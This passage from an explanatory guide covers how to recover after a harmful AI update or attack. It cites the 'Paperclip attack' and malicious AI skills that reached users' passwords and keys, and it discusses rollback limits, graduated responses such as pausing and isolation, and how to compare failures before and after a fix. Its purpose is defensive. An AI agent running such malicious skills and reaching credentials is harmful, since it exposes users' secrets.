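- **A way to deal with past harm.** Restoring the old version doesn't recover payments that the new one approved. After the Paperclip attack, Zenity advised users to replace any passwords and keys that the program might have reached. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that users had to delete installed copies themselves, even after the registry had removed the skills.

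A firm that uses a hosted model can't restore an old version that the supplier has withdrawn. The firm needs a tested alternative from another supplier, or a way to work without the model for a while. Where a rollback is possible, it can bring back a vulnerability that the update fixed, so the firm should test the old version against newly discovered attacks before relying on it again.

A full rollback is too drastic for many alarms. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends a response that grows with the severity of the risk, from extra logging, through pausing and human confirmation, to isolating the system. It also recommends comparing failures before and after a fix. This comparison takes time when failures are rare. If a failure used to occur about once every three months, there would be about a 72% chance of seeing none in a month even if the fix had done nothing.
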